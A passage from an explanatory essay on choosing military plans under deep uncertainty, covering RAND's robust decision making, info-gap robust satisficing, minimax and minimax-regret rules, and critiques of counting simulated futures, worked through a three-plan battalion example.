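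The 25% figure depends on the 2-to-1 ratio. If the first two models are equally likely, B overtakes A at about 18%. The staff should therefore check whether its choice changes under other reasonable ratios.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, developed robust decision making (RDM) for problems like this. It grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about combat simulations. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged their colleagues to use the simulations to predict the war. The colleagues declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight rather than predictions. RDM still uses simulations, but to find the conditions under which a plan fails. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes RDM's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

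*Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) sets out four steps. First, the decision-makers agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties. Analysts then run the options through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for the conditions that make each option fail, and show the trade-offs between the options. The result is usually a set of curves instead of a single recommendation.

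For the three plans, the analysis would show that A does badly when there is a hidden reserve. The staff could then design a plan in which the troops prepare for both A and B while a patrol searches for the reserve, then carry out B if the patrol finds it and A if it doesn't. If the patrol is always right and switching doesn't lower the chance of success, this plan succeeds 90%, 60% and 55% of the time under the three models. Its weighted average is 77.5%, higher than A's, and its worst case is the same as B's. A real patrol can miss a reserve, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

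RAND tested the approach on a defence problem, choosing which air-launched weapons to buy. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) compared different mixes of weapons and found one strategy that did well across a wide range of futures. A quick model assigned weapons to targets, and a scenario generator produced many thousands of possible 20-year series of military campaigns. The robust strategy depended on the rules for replacing used weapons after each campaign, as well as on the mix of weapons.

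A study of a single war could easily miss that second finding. For example, a force might start with the right mix for its first campaign, then replace exactly what it had fired and have too few of the weapons it needed for the next one. However, this study was a proof of concept that tested strategies in simulated futures, so it can't show that the recommended stockpile would do better in practice.

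Buying weapons also allows far more time for analysis than planning a battle. Leftwich and colleagues expected even a mostly qualitative first test for the Air Force to take 8 to 12 months. Workshop participants named several obstacles, including a lack of suitable models and staff.

A battalion could still use the basic idea. Testing 20 leading plans against 50 enemy models would take less than two minutes at the Swedish program's speed of about ten plans a second. Writing 50 realistic enemy models would take much longer, but officers could prepare many of them before a crisis.

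### How much error a plan can tolerate

Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) applied a related method, info-gap analysis, to defence spending. The planner sets a minimum acceptable result, then chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimates and still meet that minimum. This is a form of robust satisficing, which means seeking a result that is good enough under as many conditions as possible.

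In the three-plan example, suppose the commander needs at least a 60% chance of success, and the weights of the first two models stay in a 2-to-1 ratio. Plan A meets the 60% requirement until the hidden reserve's weight reaches 33%, and plan B meets it until that weight reaches 62.5%, so B can tolerate a much larger error in the weight. If the commander needs a 70% chance, A qualifies up to a weight of about 17% and B never qualifies, so A is the more robust choice.

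Robustness therefore doesn't always favour the cautious plan. A commander who needs a high chance of success may have to rely on an optimistic view of the enemy, and the calculation shows how optimistic that view must be. Ben-Gad and colleagues conclude that robust satisficing will usually be better than maximizing expected utility when a country is extremely uncertain about the likelihood and outcome of war. They base this on a theoretical model of spending, not on a record of countries that used each method.

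### Are robust rules too cautious?

If the weights of 60%, 30% and 10% are right, choosing the more cautious option, B, instead of A lowers the chance of success from 74% to 67%. Over 100 similar operations, that would mean about seven more failures.

A planner using minimax can give up much more than that for a tiny improvement in the worst case. Suppose plan C had a 56% chance under all three models. The planner would then choose C over B because C's worst case is one percentage point better, even though B is 14 points better if the enemy holds his line and 9 points better if he counterattacks. Mogensen and Thorstad object similarly to rules based only on extreme possibilities.

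A worst-case rule makes more sense when the enemy can see the plan and choose his response. Here B is the best plan against the hidden reserve, so mixed strategies can't raise the guaranteed chance of success above 55%. But if the uncertainty is about something the enemy doesn't control, such as the depth of a river, planning for the worst case may mean missing good opportunities.

The answer can also depend on which models the staff lists. Suppose an officer adds a far-fetched fourth model in which A has a 20% chance of success, B has 5% and C has 15%. B's worst case falls to 5%, so the minimax choice changes from B to A. Under expected utility, giving the new model a 1% weight would hardly change the result.

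Adding a bad plan can change which plan minimax regret selects. Suppose a road attack succeeds 80% of the time against infantry and 40% against tanks, while a forest attack succeeds 55% and 60% of the time. The road's largest regret is 20 points, against tanks, and the forest's is 25, against infantry, so the rule selects the road. Now add an ambush that succeeds 10% of the time against infantry and 70% against tanks. The road's largest regret rises to 30 points while the forest's stays at 25, so the rule switches to the forest. The ambush's largest regret is 70 points, so the rule doesn't select it.

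Supporters of robust methods can reply that expected utility depends on the list too. A model that nobody thought of has a weight of zero, and a precise set of weights can make this omission harder to notice. RDM at least includes a search for missing cases. In a climate study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, researchers compared policies across 1,611 possible futures and finally searched the wider range of possibilities for cases that contradicted the recommendation.

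Analysts using RDM can also count the futures in which each plan does well enough, instead of relying on the single worst case, so one far-fetched model has little effect. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Planning programs often produce many versions of one idea, which can distort a count of the futures in which each plan is best. Suppose a northern attack is best in 600 of 1,000 futures and a southern attack in the other 400. If a program adds a nearly identical northern plan, each northern version might be best in 300 futures, and the southern attack would then have the highest count. Counting acceptable results avoids this because both northern plans would do well in most of the same futures.

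But counting futures may rely on probabilities without stating them. A plan that does well in 900 of 1,000 futures can be said to have a 90% chance of doing well only if the futures are equally likely. If analysts generated twice as many futures in which the enemy has a hidden reserve, they could get a lower figure without learning anything new about the enemy. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer to this objection when analysts count sets of probabilities, because there may be no single correct set. They find the objection harder to answer when analysts count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

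A staff can reduce this problem by reporting the conditions under which a plan fails instead of how many simulated futures it succeeds in. "Plan A fails if the enemy has a hidden reserve" stays true however many of the simulations include one. The commander still has to judge how likely a reserve is, but can see that the choice depends on it.

There is little evidence that robust methods lead to better results in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM's developers have themselves called for empirical tests, and that existing studies examine how people use and perceive the tools, not long-run outcomes. Armed forces could get results sooner, because military exercises take days, while long-term policies can take decades to show results. They could have several staffs plan the same battles against live opponents, some choosing by probability of success and others by a robust rule, and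 compare how the plans perform.
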